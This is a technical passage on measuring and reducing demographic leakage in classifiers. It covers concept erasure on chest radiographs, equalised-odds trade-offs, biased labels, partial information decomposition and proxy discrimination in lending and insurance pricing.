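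LEACE also made pneumothorax much harder for a linear model to detect. Patients with tubes have the condition far more often, so an accurate linear score should be higher for them on average. LEACE makes the average score equal for patients with and without tubes, which lowers the scores of patients with tubes relative to the others. Comparisons between a patient with a tube and a patient without one accounted for 73% of the lost AUROC. The neural network lost only 0.021 AUROC, because most of the information about pneumothorax remained in a nonlinear form.

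### Erasing within label groups

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) gives patients with and without tubes the same average embedding within each diagnosis. It keeps the overall difference between the two groups that the diagnosis explains. The hospital needs diagnosis and tube labels to fit the method, but needs neither to apply it to new images.

This reduced the linear model's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. The conditional AUROC for tubes was 0.767 instead of 0.771, a difference well within sampling error. Because TC-LEACE preserves what the diagnosis reveals about tubes, an auditor who looked only at the overall AUROC would wrongly conclude that it leaks more.

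Some of the improvement could have come from the linear model using the tube as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. But TC-LEACE also had a higher AUROC than LEACE in comparisons where neither patient had a tube (0.854 versus 0.808). Neither method stopped the neural network from detecting tubes. With two other pretrained models, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, although its conditional AUROC was about 0.02 higher than LEACE's.

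One proposed defence made the leakage worse. It subtracts from each embedding the part that a linear regression on S predicts, much like a variant that *LEACE* describes for cases where S is recorded for everyone. On the radiographs, the subtraction raised the neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944.

In the lending example, suppose a representation is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else, so it reveals nothing beyond the label. Its average is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 0. Subtracting each group's average from its members' values leaves 0.5 or −0.5 in group 1, and 0.2 or −0.8 in group 0. Both averages are now zero, but each value occurs in only one group, so the representation identifies everyone's group.

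The hospital results cover only one label and one attribute. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, about 34 in each of the five test sets, so the estimates for that diagnosis group are imprecise. The researchers had also explored the same data before they settled on their hypotheses.

### Weaker results on photographs of faces

The researchers repeated the experiment on CelebA, using four pretrained models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In each pair, one attribute served as the label and the other as S, and |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model. Measured as the excess over 0.5, 92% to 97% of the original leakage remained.

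Most of these pairs were weakly associated, so the choice of audit mattered little. The overall AUROC exceeded the conditional AUROC by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

The advantage of TC-LEACE was also less certain. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce the linear model's loss in comparisons between people with different values of S. That loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the prediction failed their statistical test because correcting for the 12 tests they ran raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss for the most strongly associated pairs, and did slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest. These results favour TC-LEACE only where the label and the attribute are closely related, as they are in the radiographs.

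### The cost of equalised odds

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, uses the leakage beyond the label, I(Ŷ;S|Y), to measure how far a classifier departs from equalised odds, and compares this violation with the classifier's usefulness, I(Ŷ;Y), the information its output gives about the label. By the chain rule, the two add up to everything the output reveals about label and group together:

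$$I(\hat{Y};Y)+I(\hat{Y};S\mid Y)=I(\hat{Y};Y,S).$$

Lender A's decisions carry 0.214 bits of information about repayment and 0.205 bits about group beyond what repayment already reveals. Lender D's decisions carry 0.255 bits about repayment and no further information about group. Perfect predictions would carry 0.934 bits about repayment, also with no further information about group. Equalised odds, unlike demographic parity, therefore doesn't require a perfect classifier to give up any accuracy.

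Satisfying equalised odds can greatly reduce a classifier's predictive power when its information is imperfect. Suppose a lender that knows only postcodes approves a share a of northerners and a share b of southerners. Among people who would repay, it approves 0.64a + 0.36b of group 1 and 0.1a + 0.9b of group 0. These shares are equal only if a = b, so the lender can satisfy equalised odds only by ignoring the postcode, and its decisions then don't help predict who would repay. Lender D avoids this loss because it has better information.

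The separation-utility frontier shows the greatest usefulness possible at each level of violation of separation, which is another name for equalised odds. Xu proves that the frontier is concave if a classifier may choose at random between rules and disclose which one it used. Each further reduction of the same size in the violation then lowers usefulness by at least as much as the last. For the lender with only postcodes, the frontier is a straight line between rule A and approving everyone. Using rule A for a random half of applicants and approving the rest halves both the violation and the usefulness.

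Xu also identifies conditions under which a trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the features are independent of S among people with the same label, and every label occurs in both groups. Then the most useful classifier that satisfies equalised odds is as useful as the best classifier that ignores S, so any classifier that does better must violate equalised odds. Postcodes do not meet the first condition, because 64% of the people in group 1 who would repay live in the north, compared with 10% of those in group 0.

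Xu traced the frontier in practice by adding an estimate of I(Ŷ;S|Y) to the training objective as a penalty. On a bank marketing dataset, usefulness stayed high until the violation was close to zero, then fell steeply. On Adult and COMPAS, usefulness declined gradually. On CelebA, several rival methods looked fair judged by their yes/no decisions, but their underlying probabilities still depended on S.

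The estimate is usually too high in small samples. If Ŷ, Y and S have K_Ŷ, K_Y and K_S possible values, the average error for n people is approximately

$$\frac{K_Y\,(K_{\hat{Y}}-1)\,(K_S-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

The formula gives about 0.001 bits for the 1,000 loan applicants and 0.85 bits for one of Xu's datasets, which has 20 occupations, nine racial categories and only 2,576 people. The formula is meant for large samples, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but an auditor with so few people per category should expect to measure substantial leakage even where there is none.

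### When the recorded label is biased

All these comparisons assume that the auditor's records show the true label. If the records wrongly show defaults for 100 of the 250 people in group 1 who would repay, the recorded repayment rate is 30% in group 1 and 80% in the other group, and the imputation ceiling rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

A lender that follows these records exactly satisfies equalised odds when measured against them, and its decisions leak nothing beyond the recorded label. But it denies 40% of the people in group 1 who would repay and none of those in group 0. A second lender, which correctly approves everyone who would repay, fails the same audit because it approves 100 of the 350 recorded defaulters in group 1 and none of the 100 in group 0.

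*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that this kind of labelling error makes the ideal classifier violate equalised odds. The ideal classifier still satisfies equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people with the favourable label. Under certain conditions, training with this weaker constraint on the biased data recovers the ideal classifier. But an auditor could not use equal opportunity to choose between the two lenders, because both approve everyone recorded as repaying.

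Demographic parity does not depend on labels, and *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found it robust both when qualified people are labeled unqualified and when unqualified people are labeled qualified. In one of these cases, equal false positive rates were also robust, but equal true positive rates generally were not.

In criminal justice, the recorded label is often an arrest, while the outcome of interest is an offence. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a way to test how an audit's conclusions change under different assumptions about errors in each group's recorded labels. In its tests on two real datasets, even small label biases could call the conclusions into question. An auditor of loans could likewise recalculate the conditional AUROC under several plausible error rates.

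The direction of the resulting mistake is hard to predict, as studies of image segmentation show. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) tested a network that outlines breast tumours. Its accuracy gap between age groups was 0.040 when measured against experts' outlines and 0.056 when measured against automated ones.

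*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found the opposite on face images. As the researchers corrupted more of the labels, the measured gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. In *False Confidence* (2026), a study of neck scans, automated labels made the gap between age groups smaller but statistically significant. The labelling model and the audited model were trained partly on the same expert labels, so their outputs matched closely. This reduced random variation and made small differences look significant.

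Lenders also lack labels for the applicants they denied. Everyone with a known label was therefore approved, so the auditor cannot compare decisions among people with the same label. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the common remedy of training a model on approved applicants to predict the missing labels. This would fail for lender A, which has never approved a northerner. If the model applied the southern repayment rate of 90% to everyone, both groups would appear to repay equally often, and the auditor would calculate a ceiling of 0.50 instead of 0.65.

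## Dividing the information into shared, unique and combined parts

An auditor who doesn't know which applicants would have repaid can still separate the two sources of leakage using groups, postcodes and decisions. The leakage beyond the features only partly separates them. It is zero for both lender A and lender B because it excludes whatever the postcode and the decision both reveal. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, measures that overlap separately.

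The method splits everything that X and Ŷ together reveal about S into four parts. The shared (or redundant) part, Red, is available from either source alone. Uni(S:X∖Ŷ) is unique to the features and Uni(S:Ŷ∖X) is unique to the output. The combined (or synergistic) part, Syn, is available only to someone who has both. The four parts must satisfy

$$I(S;X)=\text{Red}+\text{Uni}(S:X\setminus\hat{Y}),$$
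$$I(S;\hat{Y})=\text{Red}+\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus X),$$
$$I(S;X,\hat{Y})=\text{Red}+\text{Uni}(S:X\setminus\hat{Y})+\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus X)+\text{Syn}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third, and applying the chain rule, gives

$$I(S;\hat{Y}\mid X)=\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus X)+\text{Syn}.$$

The leakage beyond the features therefore mixes information that anyone could get from the output alone with information that requires both sources.

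### When the classifier uses only the features

The split has four unknowns but only three equations, so in general it needs a further definition. The exception is a classifier that computes its output only from X. The leakage beyond the features is then zero, and so are its two parts, because neither can be negative. The shared part equals I(S;Ŷ), and the part unique to the features equals I(S;X) − I(S;Ŷ). Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, point out that these values hold however one defines the parts.

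| | Shared | Unique to postcode | Unique to decision | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0.278 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule D | 0.024 | 0.254 | 0 | 0 |

Lenders A and B had the same joint accuracy and joint information, but their rows in this table differ. Lender A's decisions contain all the information the postcode gives about group, lender B's contain none of it, and lender D's contain about a tenth, assuming lender D's approval rates hold within each postcode.

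For these lenders, the decomposition only rearranges two numbers the auditor already had. It becomes useful when the output depends on something not on the auditor's list of features.

### Defining unique information

Lender C's decisions depend directly on group. They leak 0.361 bits about group beyond what the postcode reveals, but the equations do not determine how much of that is unique to the decision.

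Bertschinger and colleagues base their notion of unique information on bets. Suppose a person has to bet on S after seeing only one of the two sources. A source has unique information if, for at least one such bet, seeing it is better than seeing the other.

Either source can be more useful, depending on the bet. The milder version of rule C denies 200 of the 400 group 1 members in the north and nobody else. A guesser who earns £1 for each correct guess does better with the postcodes, which allow 800 correct guesses, than with the decisions, which allow 700. The decisions are better if the guesser instead earns £1 for each group 1 member they name, loses £10 for each mistake, and may decline to guess. Naming all 500 northerners would earn £400 and lose £1,000, so a guesser with only the postcodes does best to name nobody. A guesser with only the decisions can earn £200 by naming everyone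 denied, since they all belong to group 1.

A person who sees only one source gains nothing from any link between the two. The amount of unique information should therefore depend only on how S relates to X and how S relates to Ŷ. Bertschinger and colleagues consider every joint distribution Q that preserves those two relationships, and choose the one in which the output adds least to the features:

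$$\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus X)=\min_{Q} I_Q(S;\hat{Y}\mid X).$$

Here I_Q is the conditional mutual information under Q. The minimum removes any information that comes from combining the sources, and the three equations then give the other parts.

### The split for rule C

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that a source has no unique information exactly when it is a noisier version of the other source, meaning that someone with only the other source could use it to randomly generate a substitute with the same relationship to S.

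Lender C's decisions allow this. Suppose someone who has never seen the postcodes writes "north" beside 95% of the denials and 20% of the approvals, chosen at random. In group 1, that labels 380 of the 400 people denied and 20 of the 100 approved, or 400 in all. In group 0, it labels 100 of the 500 people approved. The real postcodes also put 400 members of group 1 and 100 members of group 0 in the north. The postcode therefore has no unique information, and the rest follows:

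$$\text{Red}=I(S;X)=0.278,$$
$$\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus X)=0.610-0.278=0.332,$$
$$\text{Syn}=0.361-0.332=0.029.$$

The small combined part comes from the approved applicants. Given only the decision, an approved person has a one-in-six chance of belonging to group 1. Adding the postcode lowers that chance to zero for the 100 approved northerners, who all belong to group 0, and raises it to one in five for the approved southerners. The made-up postcodes would not change the chance, because they are unrelated to group among people with the same decision.

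### Rival definitions

In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 ways of defining the parts and find no consensus on which is best. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfies 16 of the properties compared in the paper, more than any other measure.

Two simpler measures define the shared part differently. The original measure of Williams and Beer takes the smaller of the amounts that the two sources reveal about each value of S, then averages over the values. The minimum mutual information measure takes the smaller of I(S;X) and I(S;Ŷ). Both give the same answer as the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues for rule C, but the three measures give different answers for the milder version.

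| Measure, applied to the milder rule C | Shared | Unique to postcode | Unique to decision | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.151 | 0.127 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.215 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.064 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.236 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.085 |

In the last row, the decision has no unique information, although it identifies 200 people with certainty and the postcode identifies nobody. This measure compares how much the sources reveal but ignores what they reveal. Critics soon raised the same objection to Williams and Beer's measure. Suppose S records both race and sex, which are unrelated and each have two equally common values. If one source reveals only race and the other only sex, Williams and Beer's measure still counts 1 bit as shared, while Bertschinger and colleagues' measure counts none.

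The last two columns add up to about 0.085 bits in every row, since they make up the leakage beyond the features. An auditor who only wants to know whether the lender used an extra input can rely on that sum and ignore the dispute.

Liardi and colleagues report that critics of Bertschinger and colleagues' measure say it overstates the shared part by introducing artificial correlation between the sources, and that its betting framework is too narrow. The measure also handles only two sources. Some newer measures allow negative parts, which their designers interpret as misinformation. Under those measures, the argument about classifiers that use only X fails, because a positive unique part could cancel a negative combined one.

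Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy both Williams and Beer's basic axioms and a chain rule for the variable being predicted. An auditor studying race and sex therefore can't generally find the shared information about race, then about sex among people of the same race, and add the two. Starting with sex could give a different total.

### Disparity that job-related features explain

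In fairness, the decomposition is mainly used where some features are accepted grounds for a decision and others are not. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives weightlifting ability for firefighters and a coding test for software engineers as examples of such grounds. US employment law has a business necessity defence for such requirements, and the Equal Pay Act permits pay differences explained by merit or seniority. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, by contrast, the Supreme Court held that an employer's aptitude tests were not related to the job.

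Dutta and colleagues call the accepted features critical, written X_c. Exempt disparity is the part of the disparity that the critical features explain, and non-exempt disparity is the remainder. All of lender A's disparity would be exempt if postcode were a critical feature, and none of it would be otherwise. Dutta and colleagues leave the choice of critical features to lawyers and social scientists, since it cannot be settled mathematically.

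An obvious test is to compare people with the same critical features. Conditional statistical parity requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=y\mid X_c=x,S=1)=P(\hat{Y}=y\mid X_c=x,S=0)$$

for every output y and every value x that occurs in both groups. This is equivalent to I(S;Ŷ|X_c) = 0. The classifier normally uses other features as well, so this quantity can be positive even if the classifier never receives S. It is again the sum of a unique part and a combined part. Dutta and colleagues argue that the unique part is always non-exempt, while the combined part can come from either discrimination or its absence.

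### Discrimination that leaves equal rates

Suppose a company is choosing which of 500 men and 500 women to show an advertisement for a software job. Half of each sex score above a threshold on a coding test. The company shows the advertisement to the 250 high-scoring men and the 250 low-scoring women. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, in which the output depends on whether two yes/no facts match.

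Half of each sex sees the advertisement, so the demographic parity gap is zero and the output alone reveals nothing about sex. But the company has excluded every skilled woman. Dutta and colleagues call this masked disparity. Anyone who knows both a person's score and whether they saw the advertisement can work out the person's sex with certainty, so the combined part is 1 bit and the unique part is zero.

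Conditional statistical parity detects the problem if the coding score is a critical feature. If no features are critical, the test has nothing to condition on and measures only I(S;Ŷ), which is zero.

Masking can be harmless. If the company replaced the coding score with a coin toss, it would show the advertisement to men who tossed heads and women who tossed tails. The formula would be the same, but everyone would have an even chance of seeing the advertisement, whatever their sex or skill.

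### A fair rule that fails the conditional test

Conditioning can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the coding test is biased, so that a person's score is their ability (0 or 1) plus one point if they are a man. The company also reviews samples of each applicant's code, which reveal ability exactly, and hires everyone with ability 1.

This rule is counterfactually fair, meaning the decision would not change if we changed a person's sex and kept everything that sex does not cause the same. With 250 people in each combination of sex and ability, the company hires 250 men and 250 women.

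The applicants who scored 1 on the test are 250 women with ability 1, all hired, and 250 men with ability 0, all rejected. Among them, the decision reveals sex completely, so the company appears to discriminate against men. People with this score make up half of all applicants, so I(S;Ŷ|X_c) is 0.5 bits. All of it is combined information. The unique part is zero because the output alone reveals nothing about sex.

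### Comparing the two measures

Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have and check which of them unique information and conditional mutual information satisfy.

| Desired property | Unique information, Uni(S:Ŷ∖X_c) | Conditional mutual information, I(S;Ŷ\|X_c) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero if S has no causal influence on the output | Yes | Not always |
| Positive if the output has unique information about S | Yes | Yes |
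| Detects non-exempt masked disparity | No | Only if the mask comes from critical features |
| Equals the total disparity if no feature is critical | No | No |
| Never rises when another feature becomes critical | Yes | No |
| Zero if every feature is critical | Yes | Yes |

The advertisement example shows why conditional mutual information lacks the fifth property. This measure is zero when no feature is critical but 1 bit once the company declares the coding score critical, so accepting one more feature as job-related increases the measured disparity.

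Neither measure has the fourth property, because Dutta and colleagues define total disparity causally. The total disparity is I(S;Ŷ,U), where U stands for all the background factors that affect the features but are independent of S, such as ability. It is zero exactly when the decision is counterfactually fair. For the advertisement it is 1 bit, whereas both measures are zero if no feature is critical.

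A test based on unique information can miss discrimination, but it never flags a counterfactually fair model. A test based on conditional mutual information detects more discrimination, but it can still miss some and can also flag counterfactually fair models. An auditor might therefore prefer unique information when making an accusation and conditional mutual information when deciding where to investigate.

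### Why records alone cannot decide

Dutta and colleagues prove that no observational measure has all six properties. An observational measure depends only on how often the values of the recorded variables occur together.

The proof uses two situations that produce identical records. The first is the advertisement rule, with a coding score that correctly measures skill. In the second, the test reverses women's results, so that skilled women receive low scores and unskilled women receive high ones. The company uses sex to correct this error by showing the advertisement to high-scoring men and low-scoring women, who are exactly the skilled people of both sexes.

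Sex, score and advertisement occur in the same combinations and proportions in both situations. The first property requires a measure to be zero in the second situation, because sex has no effect on who sees the advertisement there. The third requires it to be positive in the first situation, where skilled women are excluded. Any calculation based on the records alone gives the same result in both situations, so the auditor also needs to know how the scores came about.

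If the auditor does know this, Dutta and colleagues offer a measure that has all six properties:

$$M^*=\min_{U_a,U_b}\text{Uni}\big((S,U_a):(\hat{Y},U_b)\setminus X_c\big).$$

The minimum is taken over every way of dividing the background factors U into two sets, U_a and U_b. Adding U_b to the output lets the measure detect information about S that the classifier has masked. Grouping U_a with S avoids penalising the classifier for masks already present in the critical features.

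For example, suppose a hiring score is the sum of a coding result and an aptitude result. The coding result equals ability, and the aptitude result equals knowledge plus one point for men. Only the coding result is critical. Sex, ability and knowledge are independent, and each has two equally likely values. The score has 0.311 bits of unique information about sex, but M* is 1 bit. Variation in the applicants' ability and knowledge masks the other 0.689 bits.

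An alternative test follows causal paths and exempts any influence that passes through a critical feature. Dutta and colleagues show that this can exempt too much. Suppose the coding score is ability plus one point for men, the aptitude score is ability alone, and the company subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score, which leaves only the applicant's sex. Every causal path from sex to the decision runs through the critical coding score, so a path-based test would exempt the rule entirely. But the coding score alone reveals only 0.5 bits about sex, while the decision reveals 1 bit. The decomposition correctly counts the extra 0.5 bits as unique to the decision.

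### Training with each measure

Dutta and colleagues trained neural networks on four simulated advertising tasks, adding one measure at a time to the training objective as a penalty. They had designed the simulations, so they could calculate M* afterwards.

In the first task, the critical features, the other features and the training labels were all biased. Penalising unique or conditional information gave a better trade-off between accuracy and non-exempt disparity than enforcing demographic parity or equalised odds. Demographic parity also removed exempt disparity, which greatly reduced accuracy. Equalised odds had little effect because the network could satisfy it by copying the biased labels.

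In the second task, a critical feature masked most of the disparity, and only the conditional penalties reduced it. In the third, a non-critical feature masked the disparity, and only a penalty that also conditioned on that feature reduced it, so an auditor would have to suspect the right feature beforehand. In the fourth, the labels were unbiased, but the conditional penalties falsely detected disparity. They made the network much less accurate and slightly increased its true non-exempt disparity.

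On the Adult income data, with sex as S and weekly working hours as the critical feature, the output of a network trained for demographic parity contained less information about sex overall. But the conditional information was now higher than the information in the output alone, so some combined information remained. Without a causal model of the data, Dutta and colleagues could not tell whether this was masked discrimination or a false alarm.

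### Trade-offs among fairness criteria

The same decomposition can compare the output with the true label instead of the features. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use it to show where three fairness criteria overlap. Besides demographic parity and equalised odds, they include predictive parity, which requires people who receive the same decision to have the same chance of a favourable true label, whichever group they belong to. With all three violations measured in bits,

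$$\text{parity: } I(S;\hat{Y})=\text{Red}+\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus Y),$$
$$\text{equalised odds: } I(S;\hat{Y}\mid Y)=\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus Y)+\text{Syn},$$
$$\text{predictive parity: } I(S;Y\mid\hat{Y})=\text{Uni}(S:Y\setminus\hat{Y})+\text{Syn}.$$

In the lending example, repayment reveals 0.073 bits about group. The split for each rule follows from the equations and the requirement that no part be negative, so it doesn't depend on the definition of unique information.

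| | Shared by decision and label | Unique to decision | Unique to label | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Rule D | 0.024 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Rule E | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.102 |
| Perfect predictions | 0.073 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lender A violates both demographic parity and equalised odds. The 0.205 bits unique to its decisions count towards both violations, so reducing that part would reduce both. Lender A does satisfy predictive parity, because both groups repay at the same rate within each postcode.

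Lenders B and D and the perfect predictor all satisfy equalised odds. Their violations of demographic parity and predictive parity always add up to 0.073 bits, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Lender E satisfies demographic parity, so its violation of predictive parity (0.175 bits) must exceed its violation of equalised odds (0.102 bits) by 0.073 bits. All three violations can be zero only if the decision and the label together carry no information about S, which is impossible here because the groups repay at different rates.

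Hamman and Dutta's totals would also follow from the chain rule, but the decomposition shows which violations can decrease together and which have to trade off.

### When a person makes the final decision

Shared information can also suggest where a disparity came from when an auditor can't query the classifier, or when staff adjust its recommendations. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, define a feature's potential contribution as the information about S that it shares with the final decision. For lender C, the postcode's potential contribution is 0.278 of the decision's 0.610 bits.

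A feature can have a potential contribution without affecting the decision. Suppose a university records marks in two courses, each mark equals ability plus one point for men, and admissions staff look only at the first. Each mark shares 0.5 bits of information about sex with the decision, so both have the same potential contribution. But if the auditor could change each mark separately, only changes to the first would affect who gets in.

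### Estimating the parts

Calculating unique information by Bertschinger and colleagues' definition means searching over all the joint distributions Q. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum, but it grows quickly. If S, X and Ŷ have K_S, K_X and K_Ŷ possible values, the number of free quantities is

$$K_S\,(K_X-1)\,(K_{\hat{Y}}-1).$$

When the group, postcode and decision each have two possible values, the search has 2 free quantities. With twenty yes/no features instead of the postcode, X has 1,048,576 possible values and the search has about 2.1 million free quantities. A thousand applicants would leave almost all of those combinations empty, so the auditor could not estimate the two relationships that Q has to preserve.

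Treating each feature as a separate source would make the division harder. Williams and Beer's framework divides the information from two sources into 4 parts, from three sources into 18, and from four into 166. With three or more sources, some of the properties researchers want the division to have also contradict one another.

Liardi and colleagues note that few measures cover continuous data in general; some cover only discrete variables, and others only Gaussian ones (those with a joint bell-curve distribution). Dutta and colleagues sorted continuous values into bins in their audits. Coarse bins can discard feature detail that the classifier used, making shared information look unique to the output.

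For training, they replaced the search with an approximation based on correlations:

$$\text{Uni}(S:\hat{Y}\setminus X_c)\approx I(S;\hat{Y})-\min\{I(S;\hat{Y}),\,I(S;X_c)\}.$$

This is exact for jointly Gaussian variables and otherwise gives a lower bound if the information terms are exact. It amounts to using the minimum mutual information measure, so it is zero whenever the critical features carry at least as much information about S as the output does. With postcode as the critical feature, such a penalty would miss the milder lender C, which uses group to choose whom to deny.

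## Separating a feature's own predictive value from its value as a proxy

A lender may find the postcode useful because northerners default more often whatever their group, because the postcode hints at group, or for both reasons. The information shared by lender A's postcodes and decisions does not distinguish between these reasons, but an auditor who has S on record can work out how much each contributes to a prediction.

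### Omitted variable bias

In the lending example so far, northerners repaid at the same rate whichever group they belonged to, so group added nothing to a prediction based on postcode. Now suppose that group also matters, perhaps because group 1 has smaller savings, which the lender does not record. The default rates are:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 25% | 15% |
| South | 20% | 10% |

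Living in the north adds 5 percentage points to the risk in either group, and belonging to group 1 adds 10 points in either postcode.

A model that sees only the postcode learns the average risk in each one. Group 1 makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, so the model predicts 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 15 = 23% for northerners and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12% for southerners. The gap is 11 points, more than twice the difference that postcode makes within either group. This is omitted variable bias. When a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, a correlated feature absorbs part of its effect:

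$$\underbrace{11}_{\text{learned gap}} = \underbrace{5}_{\text{postcode's own}} + \underbrace{10 \times (0.8-0.2)}_{\text{absorbed from group}}.$$

The absorbed part is 6 points, but it would be zero if both postcodes had the same mix of groups, or if group made no difference to risk within a postcode. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) prove in *What is fair?* that an S with two values affects such a prediction only if both conditions fail for some of the same people. With the original repayment rates, lender A's postcode rule therefore involved no proxying in this sense, despite its 60-point gap in denials.

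The absorbed part can also be negative. If group 0 lived mostly in the north and group 1 mostly in the south, in the same proportions, the model would predict 17% for the north and 18% for the south. The postcode would seem almost irrelevant, although living in the north still adds 5 points to everyone's risk.

### Averaging over the sensitive attribute

Deleting S causes the problem, so the remedy starts by restoring it. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method for removing proxy effects without banning the contentious features. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes essentially the same procedure and justifies it mathematically.

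The lender first trains a model on both X and S. Let μ(x, s) be the risk it predicts for someone with features x in group s. The lender then averages over the groups, using each group's share of the whole population and ignoring the applicant's own group:

$$h(x)=\sum_s \mu(x,s)\,P(S=s).$$

A model without S implicitly calculates something very similar:

$$\mu(x)=\sum_s \mu(x,s)\,P(S=s\mid x).$$

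The two formulas differ only in their weights. The second uses the mix of groups among people with features x, so its weights reflect what can be inferred about S from x.

Half the applicants belong to each group, so averaging gives (25 + 15)/2 = 20% for the north and (20 + 10)/2 = 15% for the south. The gap is now 5 points, which is the postcode's own contribution. The table compares these predictions with those of the model that uses only the postcode, and with those of a lender that bans postcodes and predicts the overall default rate for everyone. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the prediction and the default rate for the person's own postcode and group.

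| | North | South | Average for group 1 | Average for group 0 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 23% | 12% | 20.8% | 14.2% | 4.0 points |
| Averaged over S | 20% | 15% | 19% | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Postcode banned | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 6.8 points |

Averaging is less accurate than using the postcode freely but more accurate than banning it, which matches the advantage Pope and Sydnor report for their method.

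Lindholm and colleagues (2024) define proxy discrimination by imagining a second portfolio of customers with the same features, the same groups and the same risk for each combination of the two, but a different association between features and groups. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it would charge the same prices in both portfolios. Suppose people moved house until each postcode had 250 members of each group, with the four risks unchanged. The postcode-only model's predictions would change from 23% and 12% to 20% and 15%, while the averaged predictions would stay the same.

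Averaging does not make the output less revealing. A prediction of 20% identifies an applicant as living in the north just as a prediction of 23% does, so anyone who sees it can still guess the applicant's group with 80% balanced accuracy. The decisions may not change either. A lender that approves the safer half of its applicants will deny every applicant from the north under both models. Averaging would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by risk or denies applicants above a fixed cut-off such as 21%.

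### Insurance prices

Insurers have a practical reason to care about this distinction, because EU law requires gender-neutral prices but allows insurers to charge for many things that correlate with gender. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate it with an invented health insurance portfolio:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers: claims / policies | 32 / 133 | 4 / 24 | 36 / 157 |
| Non-smokers: claims / policies | 28 / 131 | 48 / 301 | 76 / 432 |

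An insurer that ignores gender expects 0.229 claims from a smoker and 0.176 from a non-smoker. But 85% of the smokers are women, who claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. Averaging over gender gives 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from gender.

The new prices are slightly too low overall, covering only 110.8 of the portfolio's 112 claims. The total falls short because the effects of smoking and gender do not simply add up, unlike those of postcode and group. The insurer can raise all prices a little or choose different weights. Giving women a weight of 48.3%, instead of their actual share of 44.8%, brings the total back to 112. Lindholm and colleagues allow any weights that do not depend on the customer's features.

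Women cause 53.6% of the costs in this portfolio. They would pay 47.8% under prices that ignore gender and 45.7% under averaged prices at the original weights.

The effect also appears in real data. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* summarises an analysis of a motor insurance portfolio in which standard pricing models would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority, compared with prices that ethnicity did not influence directly or indirectly. Researchers are also developing ways to measure how much proxying a set of prices contains. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) cites work by Lindholm's group on sensitivity-based measures. A legal article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on permissible proxy power. Applying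 such a cap requires a measured quantity, such as the 6 points out of 11 that the postcode absorbed from group.

### Fixing the attribute at one value

*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) proposed a variant called train-then-mask, which also trains a model with S but then enters the same value of S for everyone instead of averaging. Entering group 0 for every loan applicant gives predictions of 15% and 10%, which preserves the 5-point gap but makes everyone look too safe. The method therefore adds a constant to all predictions, chosen to make the final yes/no classifications as accurate as possible on separate data. In this example, adding 5 points would reproduce the averaged predictions.

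The two methods can disagree when a feature has different effects in different groups. If living in the north raised the risk by 5 points in group 1 and lowered it by 5 points in group 0, masking everyone as group 1 would make the north look riskier, and masking everyone as group 0 would make it look safer. Averaging would show no difference between the postcodes, even though they differ in both groups. Ghili and colleagues prove that their method works for separable models, in which two people from the same group would be ranked in the same order whichever group they were in.

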